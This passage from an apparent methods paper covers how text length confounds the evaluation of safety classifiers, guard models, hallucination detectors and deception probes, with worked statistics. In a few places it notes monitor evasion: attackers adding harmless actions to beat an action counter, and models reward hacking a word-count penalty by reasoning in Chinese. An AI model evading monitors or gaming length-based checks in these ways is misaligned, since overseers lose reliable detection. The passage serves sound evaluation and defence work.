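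The owl comparison shows how hard it can be to decide whether a length effect is legitimate evidence. An instruction to love owls may change how much a model writes, and that difference in length would be a result of the instruction. But Amram's filter for words about animals, nature and trains removed 48% of the owl-loving model's answers and only 2% of the uninstructed model's. Longer answers have more chances to contain a forbidden word, so the filter may also have changed the difference in length. The regression removes both effects together. The detector was also not very specific here, since descriptions of an eagle-loving or train-loving assistant separated the answers about as well as the description of an owl-loving one.

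### What relying on length can cost

A length signal that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. The first section described a classifier that ranks every long text above every short one and has an AUROC of 0.7 within each half. If a share *s* of harmful texts are long and the same share of harmless texts are short, the classifier's AUROC is *s*² + 1.4*s*(1 − *s*). The table compares this classifier with one that has the same skill but ignores length.

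| Share *s* | AUROC, ranking by length first | AUROC, ignoring length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

Using length this way helps only if *s* stays above about 0.6. The loss when the relation reverses is much larger than the gain when it holds. Giving length less weight in the classifier reduces both.

The relation can change without any attacker. A developer might treat unusually short reasoning as a sign of reward hacking, then train the monitored model to reason in fewer tokens. GLP shortened Qwen3-4B's chains of thought by 75% in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' faithfulness tests. After a reduction that large, a fixed length threshold could flag most honest responses.

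An attacker can also change length easily. The attacks in the LinuxArena records had far fewer actions than the honest runs, so an attacker could evade an action counter by adding harmless actions. Models can also learn to defeat a length measure during training, even if nobody intends it. MacDermott and colleagues' models learned to reward hack a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese, possibly because Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a simple counter would count very few.

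A consequence of misbehaviour is more reliable evidence when it is hard to hide. Padding a chain of thought hides a model's shortcut from anyone measuring length, but it does not lower the TRACE score if the model can still give the leaked answer from the start. To evade TRACE, the model would have to withhold that answer when forced to respond early.

Before deciding whether to remove the effect of length, an evaluator has to ask whether length will still be related to harm in deployment. Almost all live traffic is harmless, so an unlabeled sample shows how long harmless texts are. The lengths of harmful texts are much harder to establish. If one message in a thousand is harmful, finding a hundred of them in a random sample means checking about 100,000 messages, and the people who write them can change their length at any time.

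## Per-unit scores

The simplest way to remove a classifier's response to length is to divide the total score by length. This gives a per-unit score, such as suspicious phrases per token, errors per sentence or log-probability per token. The method requires no extra data or fitted model, but it removes the effect of length only if the total grows in proportion to length, and many totals do not.

### When dividing by length works

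Suppose a classifier counts suspicious phrases (flags), and on harmless texts the average count is

flags = 2 + 0.01 × tokens

The constant 2 might come from a standard opening that every text contains.

| Tokens | Flags | Flags per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.0102 |

All three are typical harmless texts of their length. The longest looks the most suspicious by total score, but the shortest does by score per token, so dividing by length reversed the effect of length instead of removing it. On a test where harmful texts are shorter than harmless ones, this classifier would beat chance even if it could not detect harm.

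For any total that follows a straight line,

total = *a* + *b* × length

total / length = *b* + *a* / length

The per-unit score is independent of length only if the intercept *a* is zero. If *a* is positive, the score falls as texts get longer. If *a* is negative, perhaps because the classifier needs some context before it can flag anything, the score rises. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) treats a ratio as the slope of a line with a zero intercept, so using a per-unit score requires checking whether the data justify that intercept.

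An evaluator can check this by plotting the total against length and seeing whether the line through the points passes close to the origin. The plot should contain only harmless texts, because if harmful texts are longer, their extra flags would make the line steeper. The distortion shrinks as texts get longer. At 10,000 tokens the rate in the table is within 2% of 0.01, so a per-token score may be good enough for a test of only long documents.

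The relation can also be curved. If flags grow with the square root of length, perhaps because later pages repeat earlier ones, the right divisor is the square root of length. *ERR+* (2026) compares response length, its square root and its logarithm as divisors in a reward for training a reasoning model. Dividing by length gave shorter responses but greatly reduced accuracy, because it penalised hard problems too heavily. The square root still reduced accuracy somewhat, and the logarithm gave the best trade-off between length and accuracy. A poor divisor probably does more damage in training than in a test, since a model in training can change its responses to suit the reward.

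Even when the total number of flags is exactly proportional to length on average, nearly all of the false alarms from a per-token threshold can come from short texts. Suppose flags occur at random in harmless texts at a rate of 0.01 per token, and the operator's threshold is 0.03 per token. A text of 100 tokens has one flag on average and reaches the threshold with three, which happens 8% of the time. A text of 1,000 tokens has ten flags on average and needs 30, which happens less than once in a million texts.

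### Log-probability scores

Many hallucination detectors use the log-probability that a model gives to an answer. Multiple-choice benchmarks often use it too, by taking the option with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. The basic score is a sum over the tokens of the option. For a question *x* and an option *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ,

ℓ(*a*) = Σ log P(*a*ⱼ | *x*, earlier tokens of *a*)

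Every log-probability is zero or negative, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the raw sum with two corrections, dividing ℓ(*a*) by the number of characters in the option and subtracting log P(*a*), the log-probability of the option without the question. Researchers also divide by the number of tokens or bytes.

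Dividing an option's total log-probability by its token count can over-correct for length. Suppose option A has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.0 each, and option B has one token at −3.0 followed by five at −0.1. A has the higher total (−2.0 against −3.5), but B has the higher mean (about −0.58 against −1.0) because its five likely tokens raise the average.

| Score | Option A | Option B | Higher |
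|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −3.5 | A |
| Per token | −1.0 | −0.58 | B |

The model assigns A about 4.5 times the probability of B. B might be a long name whose first token almost determines the other five. Those five easy tokens raise B's average, but they are no evidence that B is right.

The same error could affect a guard model's verdicts. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 60% and "unsafe" 40%, and its tokenizer splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", with the second token almost certain after the first. The summed log probabilities are −0.51 for "safe" and −0.92 for "unsafe", but the averages per token are −0.51 and −0.46, so per-token scoring changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

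Counting characters or bytes instead of tokens makes the divisor independent of the tokenizer. One model may represent a drug's name as one token and another as five, but the name has the same number of bytes for both. However, byte counts depend on the script. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. Neither measure prevents over-correction. If A has 8 characters and B has 24, their scores per character are −0.25 and −0.15, so B still scores higher.

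Subtracting the unconditional log-probability handles B's easy tokens better. If the first token of a name determines the rest, it does so with or without the question, so the five easy tokens contribute about the same to both log-probabilities and cancel. However, this score can favour very unlikely options. If the question raises one option's log-probability from −20 to −12 and another's from −5 to −1, the gains are 8 and 4, so the first option scores higher, although the model assigns the second about 60,000 times the probability. If the question makes every token slightly more probable, the difference can also grow with length, as it can in Amram's detector of hidden instructions.

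Together, such choices can greatly change how models rank. When Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian language models under two evaluation setups, 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. One setup used raw sums and the other divided by the number of characters, but the setups also differed in question format, metric and how they averaged tasks. Dividing by characters is unlikely to have caused the reversal, because the models in that setup answered with the letter of an option, and dividing by the length of a single letter changes nothing.

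A hallucination detector's average score per token can still depend on answer length. Santilli and colleagues, as reported by Althoubi, measured how uncertainty scores correlate with answer length. The correlation was 0.9 in magnitude for negative sequence probability, which does not divide by length, and still 0.7 for perplexity, which does.

#### A prior over answer length

In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (accepted at ICML), Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects on multiple-choice benchmarks, turning a bias towards short answers into a bias towards long ones. The size of either bias depends on the distribution of answer lengths in the benchmark.

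Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, calculates the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. This removes the linear effect of length and needs no additional runs of the model. Across benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, the method consistently had less length bias than the sum or the length-normalised score.

A simplified version of the idea gives every option of *n* tokens a prior weight *w*(*n*) and applies Bayes' rule:

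P(option *i*) = P(*a*ᵢ | *x*) × *w*(*n*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*a*ⱼ | *x*) × *w*(*n*ⱼ)

The denominator is the same for every option, so the ranking depends on ℓ(*a*) + log *w*(*n*). The correction therefore adds a term to the log-probability, whereas the usual normalisation divides it. Suppose a typical option has a log-probability of −2.5 − 0.2*n*, where 2.5 is a fixed penalty for choosing that answer and 0.2 is the penalty per token. Setting log *w*(*n*) = 0.2*n* cancels the per-token penalty.

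| Tokens | Sum | Per token | Sum + 0.2 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.9 | −1.45 | −2.5 |
| 6 | −3.7 | −0.62 | −2.5 |
| 12 | −4.9 | −0.41 | −2.5 |

The sum ranks the shortest option highest and the average ranks the longest highest, although all three are equally typical. Like flags per token, the average fails because of an intercept, here the fixed term of 2.5. With the same weight, option A from the earlier example scores −1.6 and option B scores −2.3, so A still ranks higher.

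The result depends on the weight, since B would overtake A if the weight added more than 0.375 per token. An evaluator therefore has to justify the prior. Estimating it from a benchmark's correct answers would be risky if the benchmark's writers tended to make correct answers longer. A prior that removes a linear effect can also leave a curved one.

#### When the bias runs the other way

Summing log-probabilities lowers the scores of long options, but a model shown all the options together can favour them. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. For each question, they had GPT-4o write short and long descriptions of the possible answers. The table gives GPT-4o's own accuracy at identifying birds when the descriptions did not name the species.

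| Correct description | Incorrect descriptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| long | long | 71.17% |
| short | short | 62.83% |
| short | long | 45.17% |
| long | short | 92.83% |

Accuracy was lower when all four descriptions were short than when all four were long, probably because short descriptions contain less information. The fairer comparison keeps the correct description short and lengthens only the wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 17.7 percentage points.

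Dividing by length cannot help when the model answers with a letter, because the score contains no sum over the option's words. Penalising long options would help only when the correct answer is short, and would do harm when it is long. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the answer. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that none of the remedies they tried was usable in practice without such information.

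### A fixed cost in every reasoning step

Average log-probability can favour one text over another even when both have the same number of tokens. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found this in a method for choosing training data, described in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. Developers who train a model on other models' reasoning often keep the responses that their own model gives the highest average log-probability, because these should suit it best.

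Wang, Miao and colleagues collected 20 responses to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four models. They scored the responses with a 4-billion-parameter model and kept five per problem under each of four selection rules based on log-probability or entropy. All four rules favoured responses with longer reasoning steps, where a step is roughly a paragraph or a sentence. Total response length had a much weaker effect.

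Their explanation is that the first token of a step is hard to predict, because the reasoning can branch there. If *Z* is the share of tokens that begin a step, then

average = *Z* × (average over first tokens) + (1 − *Z*) × (average over other tokens)

Suppose the first token of each step has an average log-probability of −6, and other tokens average −0.3. If *Z* is the fraction of tokens that begin a step, the overall average is −0.3 − 5.7*Z*. A 1,200-token response with 40 steps scores −0.49, and one with 20 steps scores −0.40. The two responses are equally long and equally predictable within steps, so matching by length would not remove the difference. A monitor that uses the perplexity of a chain of thought could likewise respond to how the model divides its reasoning into paragraphs.

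The examples in the paper suggest that first tokens are only part of the explanation. An eight-token step that begins with "But again" has an average log-probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening averages −0.41. Their first tokens have log-probabilities of −6.69 and −5.48. Removing those tokens changes the averages to −1.51 and −0.33, which reduces the gap by about a third, from 1.74 to 1.17. The rest of the gap comes from later tokens. This is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, so the share could be quite different over the whole dataset.

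Wang, Miao and colleagues tried two corrections. The first leaves out the first token of every step and divides by the number of remaining tokens. But first tokens may also carry useful information, so the second correction keeps them and uses regression to estimate and subtract the effect of *Z*. Training on the selected data improved average accuracy over a leading earlier method by about 6.28% with the first correction and 9.08% with the second. The corrected scores therefore select better training data, but this is only indirect evidence that they no longer depend on step length.

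### Error density

The same question arises when a score counts mistakes. Professional raters of translations often deduct 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so a long translation can lose more points than a short one of the same quality. Automatic metrics learn to predict these ratings. *Penalizing Length* tested six such metrics on translations that professionals had corrected and that the paper treats as free of errors. It lengthened each passage from one segment (one or two sentences) to five.

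All six metrics gave the longer passages lower scores in all ten languages. Scores from MetricX-24, a trained metric from Google, fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the language. A minor error lowers a score by 4 points, so the added text had the same effect as one or two minor errors. Some of the decline could be legitimate if the corrected translations contain small flaws, but according to the paper, such flaws would not explain a decline this large.

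The paper traces the problem to MetricX-24's training data, in which few long passages had perfect ratings. Larger versions of the metric were not reliably less biased. The researchers trained a version to predict error density, which is the error rating divided by length, and multiplied its predictions by length to recover an error rating. This reduced the bias for passages of more than three segments. On two standard measures of agreement with human ratings, the new version scored within 1.5 points of the original.

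Training on density was unlikely to remove the bias completely. If the metric predicts a density slightly above zero for a perfect passage, multiplying by the passage's length turns this small error into a penalty that grows with length.

Adding content also differs from using more words for the same content. In a separate experiment, the paper compares 1,759 pairs of translations of the same passage, one shorter and one longer, which two professionals had judged equal in quality. MetricX-24 rated the shorter version higher in 56.4% of pairs translated from English and 51.9% of pairs translated into English. Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted as a judge, did so in only 40.6% and 42.2%, respectively. Applying the same length correction to both metrics would therefore make one of them worse.

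Error density would be a poor measure of harm in many safety tests. An invented drug dose is as dangerous in a 1,000-word answer as in a 100-word one, but the longer answer has a tenth of the error density. A model could also lower its error density by padding its answers. *Penalizing Length* avoids this problem by using density only in training and measuring quality by the total rating. A hallucination test that needs a rate could count errors per factual claim, which neutral padding doesn't change.

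### Correlations created by a shared divisor

Dividing by length can also create an association between unrelated scores. Suppose two monitors count alarms in the same texts, and their totals, *X* and *Y*, are independent of each other and of the text's length, *L*. *X*/*L* and *Y*/*L* will still be positively correlated, because a short text raises both.

The size of the correlation depends on the relative spread of each quantity, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Write these spreads as *v*_X, *v*_Y and *v*_L. For small spreads, *X*/*L* deviates from its typical value by about the relative deviation of *X* minus that of *L*. The variances of the two ratios are then proportional to *v*_X² + *v*_L² and *v*_Y² + *v*_L², and the part they share is *v*_L². Their correlation is therefore approximately

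*v*_L² / √((*v*_X² + *v*_L²)(*v*_Y² + *v*_L²))

If length and the two monitors' totals all have the same spread, the correlation between the per-unit scores is 1/2. If the spread of length is twice that of the totals, the correlation is 4/5. Lengths in a mixed test set often vary a great deal, so two unrelated monitors could appear to agree strongly.

Each ratio is also correlated with length. When *X* and *L* have equal spreads, the correlation between *X*/*L* and *L* is about −0.71, even though *X* is unrelated to length. Dividing by length can therefore create a length confound that makes a useless score appear to detect harm. Suppose the logarithms of *X* and *L* are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and harmful texts are shorter than harmless ones by one standard deviation in log length. The total *X* then has an AUROC of 0.5 for harm, while *X*/*L* has an AUROC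 of 0.69.

Karl Pearson described this effect in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. Franz describes the long dispute that followed in medicine and economics, where ratios such as body mass index and income per head are common. In 1993, the statistician Richard Kronmal recommended keeping the total as the outcome and putting the denominator into the regression as a variable of its own, together with an intercept. For a count of flags, this gives

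flags = *α* + *β* × length + *γ* × harmful + error

where "harmful" is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The coefficient *γ* is the average difference in flags between harmful and harmless texts of the same length. In the opening example, this regression would find *α* = 2, *β* = 0.01 and, if the classifier has no skill, *γ* = 0. Dividing by length in advance forces *α* to be zero, whether or not the data agree.

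*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies a similar method to models that choose between two texts. It regresses the choice on the difference in token count and then calculates the expected result for texts of equal length. All the models favoured the longer text in a set of ethical scenarios, but adjusting for length changed their accuracy by at most 0.03.

### Rows, conversations and attempts

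Averaging over a test set also requires choosing a unit of counting, the item that is given equal weight. In the opening example, pooling the texts of 100 and 1,000 tokens gives 15 flags in 1,100 tokens, or 0.014 per token, and weights every token equally. Averaging the two texts' separate rates gives 0.021 and weights every text equally. Changing the unit can therefore change a classifier's result even if none of its verdicts change.

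Demirkiran and Ernstberger found a large effect of this kind in AgentHarm-Traj, the set of 731 agent steps described in the first section. The steps, one per row, come from 197 interactions, 72 harmful and 125 harmless. Harmful interactions average 7.29 rows, and harmless ones average 1.65. The table gives the results of TS-Guard, a guard model for tool use. The last column is the F1 of a rule that flags everything.

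| Unit of counting | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row | 0.848 | 0.754 | 0.902 | 0.836 |
| Each interaction, averaging over its rows | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.535 |
| Each interaction, by majority verdict | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.714 | 0.535 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls from 0.902 to 0.719 when every interaction counts equally, but the published figures imply that its recall is about 97% whether scored by row or by interaction. Its specificity, the share of safe examples it correctly passes, is 54% by row and 58% by interaction, so its balanced accuracy rises slightly.

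F1 is lower when interactions are scored instead of rows because harmful examples make up 72% of the rows but only 37% of the interactions. False alarms therefore do much more to lower precision, which drops from about 84% to 57%. The F1 of the rule that flags everything falls even further, so TS-Guard's lead over it grows from 0.066 to 0.184. Although the row-level F1 is higher, it is weaker evidence that the guard can distinguish harmful from harmless behaviour.

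Repeated records may account for some of the extra harmful rows. At least one segment identifier appears more than once in 57 of the 72 harmful interactions and in none of the harmless ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept all the rows and changed only the row weights.

#### Matching the unit to the deployment

The right unit depends on the decision that the test is meant to inform.

| Deployment question | Unit for detecting harm | Unit for false alarms |
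|---|---|---|
| Should a guard block an action before it runs? | action | action |
| Will a review of finished runs find the attacks? | run | run |
| Can reviewers keep up with the alarms? | – | day |
| Can a persistent attacker succeed? | goal, over all attempts | user |

Reporting detection in one unit and false alarms in another can make a monitor look much better than it is. At a 1% false-positive rate per run, the Claude Opus 4.6 monitor in LinuxArena caught 42.9% of attacks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate per *action* and counted an attack as caught if any of its actions was flagged, which raised detection to 78.5% (95% interval 61.0% to 93.7%).

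The higher figure comes with a 1% false alarm rate per action, which could affect far more than 1% of runs. The 200 honest runs contain 12,494 actions, so this rate means about 125 false alarms. If the false alarms were independent and the runs equally long, about 47% of honest runs would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster, so the true share is likely lower, but it could still be many times 1%. An operator who pauses a run at every alarm needs to know the share of runs affected.

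For a guard that stops single actions, the false-alarm rate per action describes the disruption reasonably well, because each false alarm interrupts one action. But it does not measure the share of tasks the guard interrupts, which grows with the number of actions in a task.

Attackers can try more than once, so the single attempt is a misleading unit for security. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of attempts and an attacker makes eight, each with an independent chance of detection. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If the operator bans the attacker at the first detection, that chance falls to 30% with the same classifier and the same recall per attempt, because the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt escapes detection.

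Reviewers' workload depends on traffic volume as well as the false-positive rate, so a developer should report alarms per day. Grouping those alarms by conversation shows whether a few long conversations produce most of them.

### Error bars for rows from the same conversation

Rows from one conversation share a user, a topic and much of their text, so a classifier that gets one of them right will often get the others right too. Treating the rows as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. If every conversation has *m* rows and the correlation between the classifier's results on two rows of the same conversation is *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

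1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

AgentHarm-Traj has 525 harmful rows from 72 interactions. With a recall of 97%, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.5 and each interaction has the average 7.29 rows, the factor is 4.1 and the margin is 3.0 points. If the rows of an interaction always agree, the test has only 72 independent results and the margin is 4.0 points. These figures are slightly too low if some interactions are much longer than others, because the longest have a large influence on the measured recall.

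A clustered bootstrap is a common way to allow for this. The evaluator draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, then recalculates the metric using every row of each conversation drawn. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator scores both on the same draws and records the difference each time, so an unusually easy or hard set of conversations affects both.

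Demirkiran and Ernstberger used this method with 10,000 draws for the agent-step datasets, with the interaction as the unit. For LinuxArena, they drew groups of runs with the same main task and side task, because different runs of one task can also resemble each other. The 64 steps in their experiment with edited tags came from only 58 interactions. They therefore averaged Haiku's three verdicts on each version of a step, then resampled the interactions. More calls to Haiku would have made each average more precise, but only new interactions could have made the result more representative of other conversations.

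## Matching, stratifying and regression

An evaluator who decides that length should not count as evidence in a test needs to remove its effect while still measuring the classifier's skill. The evaluator can compare only texts of similar length, edit the texts until they match in length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The first and third methods also work for difficulty. Dividing scores by length rarely works, because few scores grow in strict proportion to it.

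### Length matching

To match on length, an evaluator sorts the texts into bins by length and skips any bin that lacks one of the classes. From each remaining bin, the evaluator draws equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts at random, then calculates AUROC on all the texts drawn. Repeating the draw and averaging the results reduces the influence of chance. If bin *k* holds *n*⁺ₖ harmful and *n*⁻ₖ harmless texts, the number of texts kept is

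Σₖ 2 × min(*n*⁺ₖ, *n*⁻ₖ)

In the 200-text example from the first section, matching keeps 20 texts of each class from the long half and 20 of each from the short half. The length rule's AUROC falls to 0.5, as it should, but matching discards 120 of the 200 texts. It discards more when the confound is stronger. If 90% of the long texts and 10% of the short ones were harmful, only 40 texts would remain.

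*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) applied this method to detectors that learn only from ordinary texts and give high scores to inputs that differ from those texts. The detectors used the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The table gives the AUROC of four scores before and after matching.

| Score | Toxic chat messages | Jailbreaks | Hateful tweets | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
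| CED | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.890 → 0.828 |
| D²H | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.919 → 0.530 |
| TV | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| Trajectory | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.379 → 0.395 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

CED compares a text's distance from the ordinary texts with the distances of reference examples. D²H combines the spread of a text's token activations with their drift between layers, and TV measures how much the text's distance from the ordinary texts fluctuates from layer to layer. The trajectory score is a distance based on nine features that describe how activations change across layers. Saghir adapted CED, D²H and TV from published methods, so the results do not show how well the original methods perform.

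On average, the spam messages were 2.3 times as long as the ordinary messages, and the jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as the ordinary prompts. D²H lost almost all of its apparent skill on both tasks once the lengths were matched. TV improved on both, so the length difference had obscured its skill on spam. Its score may fall with length because an average over a few tokens fluctuates more than one over many. A developer choosing a spam detector by raw AUROC would have picked D²H over TV, but TV scores far higher after matching.

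The trajectory analysis kept only 30% of the spam inputs after matching, or 59 texts in each class. The result describes lengths at which both classes occur and is weak evidence about the very short ordinary messages and very long spam that matching discards. On a held-out set of jailbreaks, matching left 18 texts per class. The trajectory score's AUROC there was 0.657, with a 95% interval from 0.488 to 0.853. Because that interval includes 0.5, the result does not establish that the score performs better than chance.

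The number of bins mattered much less. Varying it from 5 to 20 changed the trajectory score's AUROC by at most 0.021 on each task. Matching cannot help if the classes have no lengths in common, as in the CoSafe test that compared three-turn attacks with one-turn conversations.

Matching on length does not remove other problems either. The trajectory score ranked hateful tweets below ordinary ones both before and after matching. On held-out tweets of matched length, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 with the same nine features, while the distance score got 0.444. The hateful tweets formed a tighter cluster, so many of them were closer to the reference point than ordinary tweets were, even though the cluster's centre was farther away. The jailbreaks and ordinary prompts also came from different collections, so the trajectory score's 0.850 on that task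 could partly reflect the difference in source.

### Stratified AUROC

After matching, Saghir calculated AUROC over all the remaining texts together, which still compares long texts with short ones. This can understate how well a classifier separates texts of similar length. Suppose there are ten equal bins and the classifier gives every text in a longer bin a higher score than every text in a shorter one. Nine-tenths of the pairs then come from different bins, and the classifier ranks half of those correctly. Perfect ranking within each bin would give a pooled AUROC of only 0.55, and an AUROC of 0.8 within each bin would give 0.53.

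D²H may rank texts almost entirely by length. On toxic chat messages, the interval for its matched AUROC runs only from 0.493 to 0.516, about a fifth as wide as the trajectory score's. Matching keeps the AUROC of a length ranking close to 0.5 even as the sample varies, so a narrow interval would be expected if D²H ranked mainly by length. Its raw scores are therefore of little use, but the matched result does not rule out some skill among texts of equal length.

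A stratified AUROC answers that question. The evaluator divides the texts into strata of similar length, calculates AUROC in each stratum that contains both classes, and weights the results by the number of harmful–harmless pairs:

stratified AUROC = Σₖ *n*⁺ₖ*n*⁻ₖ × AUROCₖ / Σₖ *n*⁺ₖ*n*⁻ₖ

The stratified AUROC equals the AUROC over only pairs of texts from the same stratum, which make up 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs in the 200-text example. The classifier that ranks every long text above every short one has an AUROC of 0.7 among the long texts and 0.7 among the short ones. Its raw AUROC is 0.86, its matched AUROC is 0.60 and its stratified AUROC is 0.70. The matched AUROC predicts how well the same scores would rank texts if length were unrelated to harm, while the stratified AUROC measures how well they rank texts of similar length.

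Stratifying uses every text in a stratum that has both classes, but it weights each stratum by its number of harmful-harmless pairs, which depends on class balance as well as size. A stratum with 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts has 2,500 pairs, while one with 98 and 2 has 196. This weighting favours the strata in which AUROC is most precise. It also means that one average can conceal an AUROC of 0.9 on short texts and 0.5 on long ones, so an evaluator should report the strata separately if they are large enough.

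Wide strata remove only part of the confound. For example, length alone still had an AUROC of 0.607 within Demirkiran and Ernstberger's quartiles of command length. If length alone beats chance within the strata, the evaluator can narrow them, but narrower strata leave fewer pairs to compare.

#### Holding difficulty constant

Stratifying by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from the answers being tested. *Confidence Comes from Experience* groups tasks by how many of three other models solved them. It compares a model's stated confidence with an estimate that draws on how often the model succeeded at similar tasks when it was similarly confident. The comparison covers four models on nine benchmarks, or 36 combinations.

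| Benchmark | Stated confidence, all pairs | Stated confidence, equal difficulty | Record-based estimate, all pairs | Record-based estimate, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.815 | 0.817 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.904 | 0.808 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.865 | 0.722 |
| Average of all nine | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.844 | 0.788 |

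Difficulty explains almost none of the record-based estimate's performance on MMLU-Pro but much of it on LiveCodeBench, where controlling for difficulty lowers its score by 0.143. The estimate's average lead over stated confidence shrinks from 0.08 to 0.05 with the same control, so an evaluator who looked only at the raw scores would overestimate how much the model's record adds.

The estimate beat chance in 35 of the 36 combinations, all except Gemini 3.5 Flash on LiveCodeBench. That model solved 89% of the problems, and few problems were of intermediate difficulty, so the strata contained few pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With so few pairs, failing to beat chance is weak evidence that the estimate is uninformative there.

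Two problems in the same stratum can still differ in difficulty for the model under test, and *Confidence Comes from Experience* suggests that the record supplies information about this difference. The average of 0.788 is therefore good evidence that the estimate reflects more than the problems' difficulty for other models. It is weaker evidence that the estimate distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Bulut tested for that ability by collecting many answers to each problem.

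### Padding and truncation

Padding adds neutral text to the shorter examples until the lengths match. It keeps every example and can equalise length exactly, but the classifier then scores altered texts instead of the originals, and the filler itself may affect the scores.

In *Rift*, the AUROC of the deception score stayed at 1.000 in the padding test, but the test used only 20 facts and one model of 1.5 billion parameters. The lie scored higher than the honest answer for all 20 facts, yet a detector that is correct on about 86% of such pairs would also get all 20 right in one test out of 20. The result shows that the score does not depend only on length on this small set, but it could still make many errors elsewhere.

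A second experiment in *Rift* shows that padding can stop a probe from working on another model. The experiment represents each model's activations by their similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts, so a probe trained on one model can score another's. After padding, probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. But when a probe trained on Qwen2.5 scored Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly zero.

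The probe still separated the classes almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The filler had moved Phi-3's honest activations to a distance of 0.35 from its lying ones, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. The paper leaves open whether length produced the original result or the filler produced the new one.

Padding only one class introduces a new confound, because the filler itself identifies the class. In a test across five languages, padding lengthened the honest prompts from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9, so about 41% of the average padded prompt was filler, while the lying prompts had none. A probe trained on English still had an AUROC of 1.000 in the other four languages, but it could have achieved this by recognising the filler.

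A safer design pads both classes to a common length, longer than the longest original text, with filler from several neutral sources. Even good filler dilutes the harmful content, as in Chen and colleagues' tests of guard models, so a lower score after padding does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied on length. To measure the filler's own effect, the evaluator should also add the same amount of filler to texts that are already equal in length.

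Truncation instead cuts longer texts to a common length, as Ozmen and Majumdar did with their six-turn conversations. The remaining text is real, but the cut can delete the evidence behind the label. Suppose a short harmful passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in a 1,000-token text, and the evaluator keeps only the first 200 tokens. About 80% of the harmful texts lose the passage but keep the label "harmful", so a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 0.60 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). Having annotators relabel the shortened texts would solve this.

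### Residualising a classifier's score

Residualising keeps every text unchanged. The evaluator fits a regression that predicts the score *s* from length *z*, then subtracts the prediction:

residual = *s* − (*a* + *bz*)

The correction depends heavily on which texts are used to fit *a* and *b*. If harmful texts are longer and a good classifier gives them higher scores, a line fitted to both classes slopes upwards even if the classifier does not use length. Subtracting that line then removes some of the classifier's real ability to tell the two classes apart.

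Suppose half of the texts are harmful, and length and score each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Harmful texts are longer by 2 on average. One classifier ignores length and scores harmful texts higher by 2 on average, while another uses length as its score. Both have an AUROC of 0.92.

| Classifier | Original AUROC | Residualised, line fitted on both classes | Residualised, line fitted on harmless texts |
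|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Reports only length | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the first classifier, a line fitted to score against length across both classes has a slope of 0.5. Subtracting this line halves the gap between the class averages, from 2 to 1, and adds irrelevant variation from length to every score. A line fitted only to the harmless texts has a slope of zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

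The loss has a simple form if the slope is the same within each class. Let *π* be the share of harmful texts and *d* the difference in average length, in within-class standard deviations. Fitting on both classes leaves a gap in scores of

gap from both classes = gap from harmless texts / (1 + *π*(1 − *π*)*d*²)

The denominator is 2 in the example and grows with the difference in length, so the damage is greatest in the tests that most need a correction. Under these assumptions, the gap can shrink but never change sign. Pooling the classes is therefore unlikely to fully explain why Althoubi's count of hedging words fell to an AUROC of 0.474 after he adjusted it for length.

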